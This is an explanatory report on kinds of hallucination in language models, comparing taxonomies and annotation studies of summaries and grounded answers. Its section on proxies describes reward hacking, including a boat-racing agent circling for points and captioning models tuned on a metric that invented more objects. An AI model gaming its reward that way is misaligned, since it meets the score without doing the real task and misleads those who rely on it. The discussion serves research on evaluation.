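# Kinds of hallucination in language models, and whether one mechanism can explain them

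## What hallucination means and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Hallucination is the usual name for fluent output that lacks the support it should have. For example, a model may cite a court case that never took place, or summarize an article and include a claim the article doesn't make.

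Researchers disagree about where the support has to come from. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) applies the term to fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". These are two different faults, because a document can support a false sentence, and a true sentence may have no support in any document at hand.

A category this mixed raises two questions. The first is whether all these errors could come from a single mechanism, or whether they are several unrelated faults with the same name. The second is which errors arise because developers train models to score well on a flawed measure of quality, and which arise because a model lacks the fact or misreads its input text.

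### One article and three sentences

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a news article that says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and pairs it with a summary that gives the year as 2021. It also includes two sentences about things the article doesn't mention.

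| Sentence in the summary | Relation to the article | In the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. | Contradicts it | False |
| Merck makes the vaccine, and one dose is enough. | Adds to it | True |
| The vaccine also protects against Marburg virus. | Adds to it | False |

The article gives the correct year, since the FDA (2019) dated its approval letter to the drug company Merck 19 December 2019. "First" is correct only if it means the first Ebola vaccine approved by the FDA. The European Union and the World Health Organization had approved the same vaccine a month earlier, as Winsor (2019) reported for ABC News in *Ebola vaccine approved by FDA*. *Ebola Vaccine Product Information*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is the evidence for the additions. It confirms the manufacturer and the single dose, and states that the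 vaccine does not protect against the group of viruses that includes Marburg.

Researchers call the sentence about 2021 a contradiction, or intrinsic error, and the sentences about Merck and Marburg unsupported additions, or extrinsic errors. A checker who has only the article cannot tell the two additions apart, but one who also has the CDC page will accept the sentence about Merck and reject the one about Marburg.

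Contradictions also vary. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses the same article with a different bad summary, in which the FDA rejected the vaccine. A wrong year and a reversed decision both count as contradictions, but it is not at all clear that they have the same cause.

### Tasks with a source and tasks without one

Summarising an article is a grounded task, meaning that the answer has to come from a source the user supplies. A closed-book task has no such source, so the model can use only what it retained from training. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. Because the model had no document to consult, its answer could conflict only with the record of who won.

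The Ebola example changes in the same way when the article is removed. If a user asks when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine and the model answers "2021", the answer is a false claim about the world, but it contradicts no source because none was provided. The bad summary gave the same wrong year, but in that grounded task the correct year was in the prompt and the model failed to carry it over. In the closed-book task, the model had to produce the year from memory, so one could fix the first fault without fixing the second.

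Many working systems use both supplied text and what the model retained from training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and places them in the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The passages can conflict with what the model retained, so Liu and colleagues require every evaluation to fix a "conflict policy", a rule for which information takes precedence. In summarisation the article takes precedence, even over true outside knowledge, while in open question answering the facts of the world do.

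### How the word reached chat assistants

Ji and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision work by Baker and Kanade, where it was a positive term for filling in plausible detail that an image lacks, for instance to sharpen a low-resolution picture. Liu and colleagues start their history later, with machine translation. The two accounts are compatible if the first covers the origin of the word and the second covers its use for a fault in generated text.

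By 2018, researchers in at least two fields were using "hallucination" to name a fault. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied programs that describe photographs and sometimes mention objects that are not there. One program described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench, though the picture had no bench. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) reserved the term for output "completely untethered from the source material", so a translation with one wrong word would not have qualified.

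Summarisation researchers use a broader definition. Liu and colleagues attribute to Maynez and colleagues (2020) the view that a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. Ji and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a model that reproduces a real person's email address memorised from its training data. They counted this as hallucination because the address, though accurate, does not occur in the text that the user supplied.

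Chat assistants often had no source document to be faithful to, and the meaning of "hallucination" expanded to include plain factual errors. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) divide hallucinations into failures of factuality, meaning agreement with the world, and failures of faithfulness. They use faithfulness to mean more than agreement with a source. Their examples include a model that answers a question about the capital of France when the user wanted the question translated into Spanish, and one that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3. Some researchers now apply the word "hallucination" to actions as well. Liu and colleagues cite MIRAGE-Bench, a set of tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), which counts actions as hallucinations when they do not fit the instructions or the state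 of the agent's surroundings.

The meaning widened unevenly. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), which collects definitions by year and field, lists one from 2017 that already required the content to be incorrect as well as unsupported. A 2019 definition from translation research required only that the output contain more information than the reference text. The true sentence about Merck would be a hallucination only under the later definition. The word now covers outputs as different as a translation unrelated to its original, a correct detail about a drug company, and a slip in algebra. That range gives some reason to doubt a common mechanism, but not a decisive one, since different symptoms sometimes have the same cause.

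### The stages of training

Any common mechanism would presumably lie in how developers make these models, and they do it in stages.

Pre-training comes first. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. After the words "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in", it might give "2019" a probability of 0.4 and spread the rest over other years and words. The training procedure looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. For a text with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss

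L = −Σ log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions *t* in the text. If the next token is "2019", a probability of 0.4 adds about 0.92 to the loss, and a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.11. Over an enormous quantity of text, as Huang and colleagues describe, the model picks up grammar, knowledge of the world and some capacity to reason.

The loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, so it rewards true statements only where the text is true. Training on a document with the wrong year makes the model more likely to predict that year. The probabilities must also add up to one, so a model with no information about the vaccine still has to assign them to something. Most of the probability will go to years, because a year fits the sentence.

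After pre-training, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to answer. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, then train the model further on these demonstrations, usually with the same next-token loss.

In both of these stages the model imitates existing text, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own output. The model writes a response, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward), and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices. It then supplies the reward for far more responses than people could read. The assistant's training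 therefore maximises a prediction of what human raters would like, and raters do not always know what is true.

Reinforcement learning from checkable outcomes, which has become a large part of training since about 2024, replaces the preference model with a test. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming task, it runs the generated code and records whether the code passes. The reward does not depend on anyone's preferences, so it is much harder for the model to raise it through flattery. But the reward covers only what the program tests. In the simplest setup, a correct final answer earns the full reward even if the reasoning before it contains false statements.

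### Scores that stand in for goals

A rater's predicted preference and a passed test are both proxies, which are measurable scores that developers use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly, such as an answer that is true and useful. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with the goal. Reward hacking occurs when training produces behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving the goal. Specification gaming is a near-synonym that is slightly broader. It covers any system that satisfies its objective as literally stated but defeats the purpose, whether or not reinforcement learning produced the system. Neither term implies that the system intends anything. The rest of this report uses "proxy optimisation" for both.

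The standard illustration comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play in 2016. The goal is to finish ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program learned to steer the boat in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it still scored higher on average than human players.

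In an early example from image captioning, training models to raise a score also increased hallucination in some of them. The score, CIDEr, is commonly used to rate captions by their similarity to captions that people wrote for the same picture. A caption can score well even if it mentions an object that isn't there. For one photograph, a caption with a non-existent bench scored 0.87, while an accurate caption scored 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues compared two versions of each of five captioning models, one trained to imitate human captions and one tuned with reinforcement learning to raise CIDEr. The CIDEr score rose in all five. The share of captions with an absent object rose in three, stayed at 17.7% in a fourth and fell from 15.4% to 14.4% in the fifth. The largest rise was in a model named TopDown, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues hypothesise that CIDEr penalises invented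 objects too lightly, which fits the mixed results better than the idea that it always rewards them.

The same figures also limit what the proxy can explain. TopDown invented objects in 8.4% of its captions before anyone had tuned it to raise CIDEr, and that rate needs some other account. Rohrbach and colleagues found a candidate in the habits of language. The models that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that a text-only model would also have made, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli because "fork" so often follows in captions of that kind. (One could call the imitation loss a proxy as well, but on so loose a reading every product of training would be proxy optimisation, and the term would explain nothing.)

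So the reward can cause some of a model's errors of one kind, while the rest were there already. The two questions can therefore have different answers. A single mechanism, such as a tendency to follow familiar word patterns, might lie behind many hallucinations without being proxy optimisation. A flawed reward might then add to some kinds of error and not affect others.

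## Contradicting a source and adding to it

To ask which kinds of error a flawed reward might cause, we need kinds that do not overlap. For grounded tasks, three logical relations between a source *S* and a single claim *c* in the output can define them. *S* entails *c* if *c* must be true whenever *S* is true. *S* contradicts *c* if the two cannot both be true, which means that *S* entails the denial of *c*. *S* is neutral towards *c* if it entails neither *c* nor its denial. A contradiction is then a claim that the source rules out, and an unsupported addition is a claim towards which the source is neutral.

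Every claim falls under exactly one of these relations if the source is consistent. A source passage that contradicts itself can both support and refute the same claim. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had to remove such passages from *FaithBench*, for which they collected human labels for summaries by ten language models.

The definitions don't depend on whether a claim is true. Bao and colleagues point out that if a passage says water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless contradicts the passage but is still true. The definitions apply to individual claims rather than whole summaries, so one part of a sentence can contradict the source while another part adds to it.

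### Two ways of drawing the line

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) set out the split for summarisation, sorting errors by where the wrong material came from. An error was intrinsic if the model misused material in the document, and extrinsic if it brought in material from outside. Ji and colleagues later called an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can't be verified from the source. This report uses their definitions instead.

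The two definitions often agree, but not always. One of the articles that Maynez and colleagues used reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It names Sadiq Khan of the Labour party as his likely rival and Boris Johnson as the sitting mayor. Several programs summarized the article, and their summaries include examples of all four combinations of origin and logical relation.

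| | The article rules it out | The article leaves it open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material from the article | The candidate sought Labour's nomination | Sadiq Khan is a former mayor of London |
| Material from outside | The candidate is called Nigel Goldsmith | The election takes place in 2016 |

Maynez and colleagues classify the claim about Khan as intrinsic, although nothing in the article contradicts it, and "Nigel" as extrinsic, although the article gives his name as Zac.

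A definition by origin already contains a guess about the cause of an error. Maynez and colleagues suspected that a model with a poor internal representation of the document would misassemble its contents. They expected a model to add outside material if its text-writing component worked like an open-ended language model and relied too little on the document. The logical definition contains no such guess, and an annotator can apply it using only the document and the model's output. So when an experiment finds different causes for "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" errors, readers need to know which definition its labels follow.

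### What the first annotation found

Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. For each article, they collected four summaries written by programs and the one written by the journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if it contained at least one word that all three had marked.

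The programs were PtGen, which can copy words from the article; TConvS2S, which also uses the article's topics; and TranS2S and BertS2S, which are built on the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. TranS2S learned only from XSum, while BertS2S started from a pre-trained model. In a second round, annotators used the article and web searches to judge whether each program's hallucinated summaries were true. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer.

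| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either | Extrinsic error, but summary true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | Not judged |

The last column is a share of all summaries, so dividing it by the extrinsic column shows how often additions were true, from 3.5% for PtGen to 10.3% for BertS2S. Maynez and colleagues state that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, which is right for three of the programs and very slightly too high for BertS2S. "Erroneous" here also covers summaries on which the annotators disagreed, because a summary counted as true only if all three judged it true.

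The journalists' sentences introduced the articles on the BBC's site and often contain true details that the rest of the article lacks. A program that learns to imitate such sentences learns to add details. All four programs did so, though none more often than the journalists, and PtGen and BertS2S did so significantly less often. The frequency of additions therefore looks like successful imitation, but the programs lacked the journalists' knowledge of the events. Pre-training seems to have supplied a little of it, since about 10% of BertS2S's summaries with additions were true, compared with 5% for TranS2S.

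Imitation explains intrinsic errors less well. Every program made them more than twice as often as the journalists did, and the difference was significant in each case. This is some evidence that the two kinds of error had different causes in these programs, but it is indirect, because nobody trained the same programs on summaries without additions for comparison.

The annotators agreed fairly well. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It was between 0.67 and 0.73 when they sorted words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, and between 0.88 and 0.91 when they judged whether summaries were true. They apparently found it harder to decide what an article supports than what is true, even though they had the article on the screen.

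These rates are out of date. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) cites an error rate below 5% for GPT-3 on news, but reports inconsistencies in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries of conversations. According to *HalluLens* (2025), ordinary summarisation is now a less demanding test for advanced models. The remaining difficulties often involve sources that are noisy or that conflict with accepted facts.

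### Additions that are true

Judging a whole summary as factual or not hides the true details it adds. For example, a sentence that correctly supplies the year 2016 but names a non-existent MP, Zac Goldwin, counts as not factual. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, instead judged individual entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers. They had BART, a pre-trained model of the period, summarise 800 XSum articles, and they extracted 2,838 entities from the summaries. Two of them and three graduate students checked each entity against the article and, where the article didn't support it, against the web.

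The article supported 1,921 of the entities (68%). Another 441 (16%) were additions that the annotators confirmed as true, and 421 (15%) were additions they counted as non-factual. The remaining 55 (2%) misused material from the article. So the annotators confirmed 51% of the added entities, but the share that was true may be higher, because they counted an entity as non-factual when they couldn't find out whether it was true. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.81 on a sample of 800 entities.

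This 51% does not refute the 10% or less that Maynez and colleagues found, because the first figure is a share of individual additions and the second is a share of whole summaries. If a summary contains two independent additions, each with an even chance of being true, both will be true only a quarter of the time. BART was also newer than the models Maynez and colleagues tested, and their count required three annotators to agree.

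Cao and colleagues then looked for a trace of the difference in probabilities. For an entity *e* in a summary whose other words are *r*, they computed

p_prior(*e*) = P(*e* | *r*) and p_post(*e*) = P(*e* | *r*, *S*),

which are the probabilities that a model assigns to the entity without the article and with it. False additions clustered near zero on both measures. True additions mostly had a high probability given the article, as supported entities did. For instance, one article mentions only a "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article states neither his title nor his first name, but it gives enough clues for a model that has met him before.

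By this measure, a true addition resembles a supported statement more than it resembles a false addition. This suggests that models produce unsupported additions in at least two ways, by recalling a fact and by guessing to fill a gap. The evidence is limited because the probabilities came from separate models trained to fill in blanked-out words, not from the summariser, and because a classifier based on them and on word overlap recognised only 56% of the false additions. The classifier did judge truth more accurately (91%) than a simple check for whether the entity appears in the article (81%), but the simple check was practically as good at finding additions.

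Cao and colleagues also used the classifier as a reward to train a summariser, penalising it only for entities that the classifier labelled false. In one setting, the share of entities labelled true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and true additions became somewhat more common. However, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the score. Two automatic measures of faithfulness that were not used in training rose less, from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3.

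### Whether a true addition is an error

Cao and colleagues argue that adding information missing from the source is not always a fault, since a reader who has never heard of Mr Juncker benefits from learning what office he holds. Maynez and colleagues agree, as long as the summary is true and the addition improves it, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus. Human summarisers also draw on background knowledge. A good match report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game.

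Ji and colleagues note that most of the literature treats additions with caution because they cannot be checked against the source. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) labelled responses that models wrote from supplied documents. They counted even possibly true additions as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. Cao's own figures support this caution, since only about half of the added details were true.

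Whether an addition to the source counts as a fault depends on what the task permits. Ji and colleagues report very low tolerance for hallucination in summarisation and in data-to-text writing, where a model turns a table or record into prose. Tolerance is higher in open conversation, where a reply should also be engaging. The instructions a checker later receives can determine whether an added sentence is acceptable, but they don't change how the model produced it. For questions about causes, it is safer to record separately whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

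The choice of what to count also changes which models look reliable. Bao and colleagues label a clear hallucination "benign" if a reader would accept it because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. They use "extrinsic" only for additions that are not factual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries, which ranked it fourth of the ten models. When questionable and benign cases were also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second to first. The 49% and 84% rates are far above normal because the researchers picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

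### Cases on the boundary

Most of the hard cases depend on what background knowledge, *K*, a reader is allowed to combine with the source, *S*. A claim counts as supported if *S* and *K* together entail it, so more claims can count as supported as *K* grows.

Valid inferences are the easiest case. Maynez and colleagues don't count paraphrases, or anything else the document implies, as hallucinations. If an article reports that all the schools in a town closed on Monday and names one of them, a summary may say that this school closed on Monday. Inferences that are only likely are harder to classify. In a conversation that Ferracane and colleagues studied, Greg and Betsy discuss who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Most readers would assume the same, but Johnny could be a nephew.

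Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors they found in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller language model, but only 1% of the errors in BART's summaries. They point out that speakers leave out what they both know, so a useful summary may have to put some of it back. Wrong guesses matter more in some domains than in others. Inferring from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is riskier than inferring a family tie.

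Whether added background knowledge counts as an error depends on what *K* contains. Ferracane and colleagues record a world-knowledge error when a summary expands a speaker's "Biden" to "Joe Biden". Bao's scheme would presumably treat the added first name as benign. Maynez and colleagues describe a journalist who writes "President Obama" about an article that mentions both Obama and the presidency without connecting them. They call this intrinsic because both parts come from the article. Cossio lists irrelevant background knowledge and causal links that the source does not support as summarisation errors.

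Suppose an article reports 120 patients at one hospital and 80 at another, and a summary gives the total as 200. That number appears nowhere in the article, but it follows if no patient was counted twice. A total of 210 contradicts the article, even though the article gives no total. A total of 190 is harder to classify, because ten patients might have moved from one hospital to the other and been counted at both. Whether a claim follows from a source or contradicts it can therefore depend on an assumption that neither text mentions.

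Finally, a user may ask something that the source does not answer. Niu and colleagues instructed models to reply in such cases that they could not answer from the given passages. A model that invents an answer instead makes an unsupported addition, even if the answer is true. This differs from supplying Mr Juncker's first name, because the model should have abstained. It is closer to a guess in a closed-book task, even though the prompt contains a source. Some detection research leaves this case out. For example, the experiments in *LUMINA* (2025) used only the answerable questions from the HalluRAG dataset, which also has unanswerable ones.

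### Conflict and baseless information in RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues built the largest of these collections, with 17,790 responses by six models from 2023 or earlier. They classified each error as either a conflict or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle.

| Label | Source | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
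| Subtle conflict | A reviewer struggled to find a table because the restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

The subtle labels are harder to justify than the evident ones. A full restaurant can also be in a crowded area, so the source does not strictly contradict the claim labeled a "subtle conflict". The response misuses the reviewer's words, which fits Maynez's definition, based on where the material came from, better than the one based on logical contradiction. It is also unclear why invented hours are labeled subtle and an invented delivery service evident.

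The tasks were to answer everyday questions from three retrieved passages, to describe a business from a structured record and customer reviews, and to summarise news. Error rates differed sharply between the tasks.

| Task | Responses | With at least one hallucination | Marked spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Data-to-text writing | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
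| Summaries of older news | 3,768 | 30.9% | 1,474 |
| Summaries of recent news | 1,890 | 27.6% | 598 |
| All | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 |

Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. An extra tag marks additions that may be true, and it covers 13.5% of all spans. With the six models combined, it covers 29% of the spans in question answering and 8% in news summaries. The annotators did not verify these additions, so the figures are not comparable with the 51% that Cao and colleagues reported.

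Part of the high hallucination rate in data-to-text writing comes from how models handle missing data. Some fields in the business records hold the value "null", which means that no information is available, but models often wrote that the business lacked the feature. Niu and colleagues labelled this evident baseless information, because the records don't show whether the business has the feature. These errors account for 1,642 spans, including 209 of GPT-4's 354 in this task. Under this label, the error counts as an addition to the source, but the model probably misread "null" as "no", which is closer to the slips that produce contradictions.

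### What the annotators disagreed about

Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth response, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, so they agreed less often on exactly where an error was than on whether a response contained one. These percentages are not corrected for chance. If each annotator had marked about 43% of responses at random as containing an error, they would have agreed on 51% of responses, so 91.8% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83.

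Bao and colleagues show more clearly where annotators disagree. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 at chance level. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly bad, and 0.58 when questionable cases had their own category and benign ones counted as consistent. Their summaries were unusually hard, so the drop in alpha is more informative than its level.

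Some of the disagreement came from oversight. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in places. It rose greatly after they discussed their differences, because they had missed errors that they acknowledged once a colleague pointed them out. The remaining disagreement was mostly over the borderline labels. More careful reading would not remove it, because annotators who allow different background knowledge will give different answers about the same sentence.

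None of these figures isolates how often annotators confuse contradictions with additions, because each also reflects missed errors or disputes over borderline cases. That confusion matters most for comparing causes. If some contradictions are labeled as additions and some additions as contradictions, any real difference between the two kinds will look smaller than it is, and researchers may mistake two mechanisms for one.

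## Faithfulness, factuality and the training data as a third standard

How a claim relates to a source is separate from whether the claim is true, and the two can combine in six ways. The article about the Ebola vaccine gives examples of four. The other two require a source that is wrong, so suppose someone changes the approval date in the article to 2021.

| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source supports it | Approved in 2019 (original article) | Approved in 2021 (altered article) |
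| The source contradicts it | Approved in 2019 (altered article) | Approved in 2021 (original article) |
| The source does not address it | Merck makes the vaccine | The vaccine protects against Marburg virus |

Only claims in the top row are strictly faithful, and only claims in the left-hand column are factual. The two standards differ on claims that are supported but false, contradicted but true, or unaddressed but true.

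If everything in the source is true, the first two of these cells are empty, because anything the source entails is true and anything it contradicts is false. A test built from accurate articles therefore cannot show whether a model that answers "2019" got the date from the article or from what it learned in training.

### How two surveys divide the errors

Huang and colleagues split failures of factuality into two kinds. A factual contradiction conflicts with known facts, such as the claim that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. A factual fabrication is a claim that nobody could verify, such as the claim that the construction of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. They also count overclaims as fabrications, such as the claim that the tower is widely recognised as the start of the green architecture movement. Contradictions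 belong in the "false" column of the table, and so do most fabrications, though a claim that nobody can verify might still be true.

Of the three sub-kinds of faithfulness failure, only context inconsistency has a clear place in the table. In the survey's example, a passage says that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places the origin in mountain ranges, so the error belongs in the "contradicts" row. Context inconsistency seems to include unsupported additions as well, because Huang and colleagues also apply the term to a model that treats a nurse as female when the user's text doesn't mention gender.

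The table leaves out the other two sub-kinds, instruction inconsistency and logical inconsistency, because it compares a single claim with a source and with the world. A model that answers a question it was asked to translate is inconsistent with its instructions, but its answer may not be false or contradict any document. A mistake in algebra is a logical inconsistency because two of the model's own statements conflict.

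*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses three categories instead. Input-conflicting hallucinations conflict with the user's input, context-conflicting ones with text the model generated earlier, and fact-conflicting ones with established knowledge of the world. *Drowzee* (2024), a paper on automated tests for the fact-conflicting kind, includes disregard for the user's instructions under the input-conflicting kind. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

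| Fault | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts with a supplied article | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting |
| Disregards the instruction | Instruction inconsistency | Input-conflicting |
| Conflicts with the model's own earlier text | Logical inconsistency | Context-conflicting |
| Conflicts with the world | Factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting |

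"Context" thus means the supplied text in one scheme and the model's own text in the other. Some later work mixes these meanings. For example, *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses the three "conflicting" labels but describes the context-conflicting kind as contradicting information the user provided. Anyone who compares "context" error rates across papers may therefore be comparing misreadings of a supplied text with self-contradictions.

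In both schemes, one error can belong to two categories. A summary that gives 2021 when the article correctly gives 2019 contradicts both the article and the facts, so the categories cannot be treated as separate causes.

### Whether a true answer counts as faithful

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, reject the division into faithfulness and factuality. They argue that it treats any factually correct output as faithful, even one that contradicts the input. In their example, a passage gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but conflicts with the passage, so they call it an intrinsic hallucination.

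The definitions in Huang and colleagues don't have this consequence. They define a faithfulness hallucination as a departure from the user's input or a lack of self-consistency, whether or not the output is true. They would class the Google answer as a context inconsistency, and one of their own examples of an unfaithful response, "The capital of France is Paris", is a true sentence. The charge has a better basis in the survey's abstract, which describes hallucination in general as "plausible yet nonfactual content". If that phrase were the definition, it would exclude the Google answer.

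Hajji and colleagues also object that the division confuses the source of an error with the criterion for judging it. But Huang and colleagues define their categories by what an output conflicts with, and they sort causes into data, training and inference in a separate part of the survey.

The confusion is clearer in the proposed replacement, where Hajji and colleagues label intrinsic errors "input-contradicting", which describes a test, and extrinsic errors "knowledge-gap", which describes a cause. They then attribute extrinsic errors to a failure to recognise or retrieve knowledge that the model ostensibly has, which is a different cause from a gap. They are still right that pooling errors of different kinds in an experiment can hide a difference between them, and they designed their own detection experiment to look for such a difference.

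### Sources that are wrong, inconsistent or silent

To separate faithfulness from factuality, a test needs sources that contradict the facts or leave the question open. FaithEval, a set of about 4,900 problems by Ming and colleagues, includes such sources. Each problem pairs a question with a passage of one or more documents. *HalluLens* describes three types of problem.

In the counterfactual type, the passage contradicts common sense or world knowledge, and the correct answer is the one in the passage. For the altered Ebola article, that answer would be "2021", but a test of factuality would accept "2019" instead.

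In the inconsistent type, different documents support different answers. If one article gives 2019 and another gives 2021, the passage as a whole both supports and contradicts each year, so neither answer belongs to just one row of the table. Hajji and colleagues treat all such questions as unanswerable.

In the unanswerable type, the passage lacks the answer, and the model should reply that the answer is unknown. Even a true answer from memory counts as an error. The table has no cell for abstention, since a model that abstains makes no claim about what the answer is.

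A program marks a response correct if it contains the expected answer. Strict scoring accepts only one expression, such as "unknown", while looser scoring also accepts phrases with a similar meaning. *HalluLens* reports that models often fell back on common sense when a passage was counterfactual, and often gave confident wrong answers when the passage didn't contain the answer. It also reports performance gaps from 13.6% to 68.4% across chat models, and finds that recent models were not necessarily more faithful. At about the same time, models appeared much more faithful when writing ordinary summaries. In December 2024, one public leaderboard put the rate at which GPT-4o's summaries were inconsistent with news articles at 1.5%.

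A wrong answer to a counterfactual problem is hard to interpret, though, because the model may have misread the passage, or it may have processed the passage correctly and still given the answer it retained from training. Both errors get the same score, but only the first is a failure of reading. In the second, the model has applied the wrong policy for resolving conflicts between the passage and its training, and a user who wanted the truth might prefer its answer.

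The wording of the question can remove the ambiguity. *HalluLens* gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where they took place "according to the doc", and the model answers Paris. Paris did host the Games, but the question was about the document, so the answer is wrong by either standard. Without "according to the doc", the answer would be factually correct but unfaithful to the document, and the evaluator would have to choose which standard to apply.

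### The training data as a standard

In a closed-book task there is no document to be faithful to, but *HalluLens* proposes consistency with the training data as a standard besides factuality. The paper, which introduces a benchmark (a standard set of tests), reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. It treats output that is false about the world but consistent with both as a failure of factuality, which it considers a separate problem.

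On this definition, an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. This is a new use of "extrinsic". The sentence about Merck is an extrinsic error for Ji and colleagues, but in the training-data sense it is not an error if the model learned who makes the vaccine. It could still be an intrinsic hallucination, because *HalluLens* counts both contradictions and content that the input doesn't support as intrinsic. The same error can therefore be extrinsic in one paper and intrinsic in another, even when both cite Ji and colleagues for the terms.

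In the paper's examples of the new standard, the model's training data end in September 2023, and the assessment dates from December 2024.

| Answer | Against the input | Against the training data | Against the world | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo in 2021 | No source | Supported | Out of date | Not a hallucination |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Cape Town | No source | Unsupported | False | Extrinsic |
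| The 2024 Olympics were in Paris (the document says Mars) | Contradicts it | Not relevant | True | Intrinsic |
| Storyhouse in Hong Kong is a bookstore known for its unique collections | No source | Unsupported | No such shop | Extrinsic |

The Tokyo answer was correct when the training data ended and became false in the summer of 2024. The model reproduced what it had learned, so *HalluLens* doesn't count the answer as a hallucination. Cape Town has never hosted the Summer Olympics, so no accurate text from any date would support that answer.

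The bookstore example shows that a claim can be "inconsistent with the training data" without being contradicted by it. Presumably nothing in the corpus contradicts the claim that Hong Kong has a shop called Storyhouse, because someone invented the name for the test. The description counts as a hallucination because nothing in the corpus supports it. *HalluLens* makes this rule fairly explicit by exempting any content that some part of the training data supports.

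This standard and factuality can give different results. The Tokyo answer is false but supported by the training data. If a model makes up the year a small company was founded and happens to be right, its answer is true but has no support in the training data.

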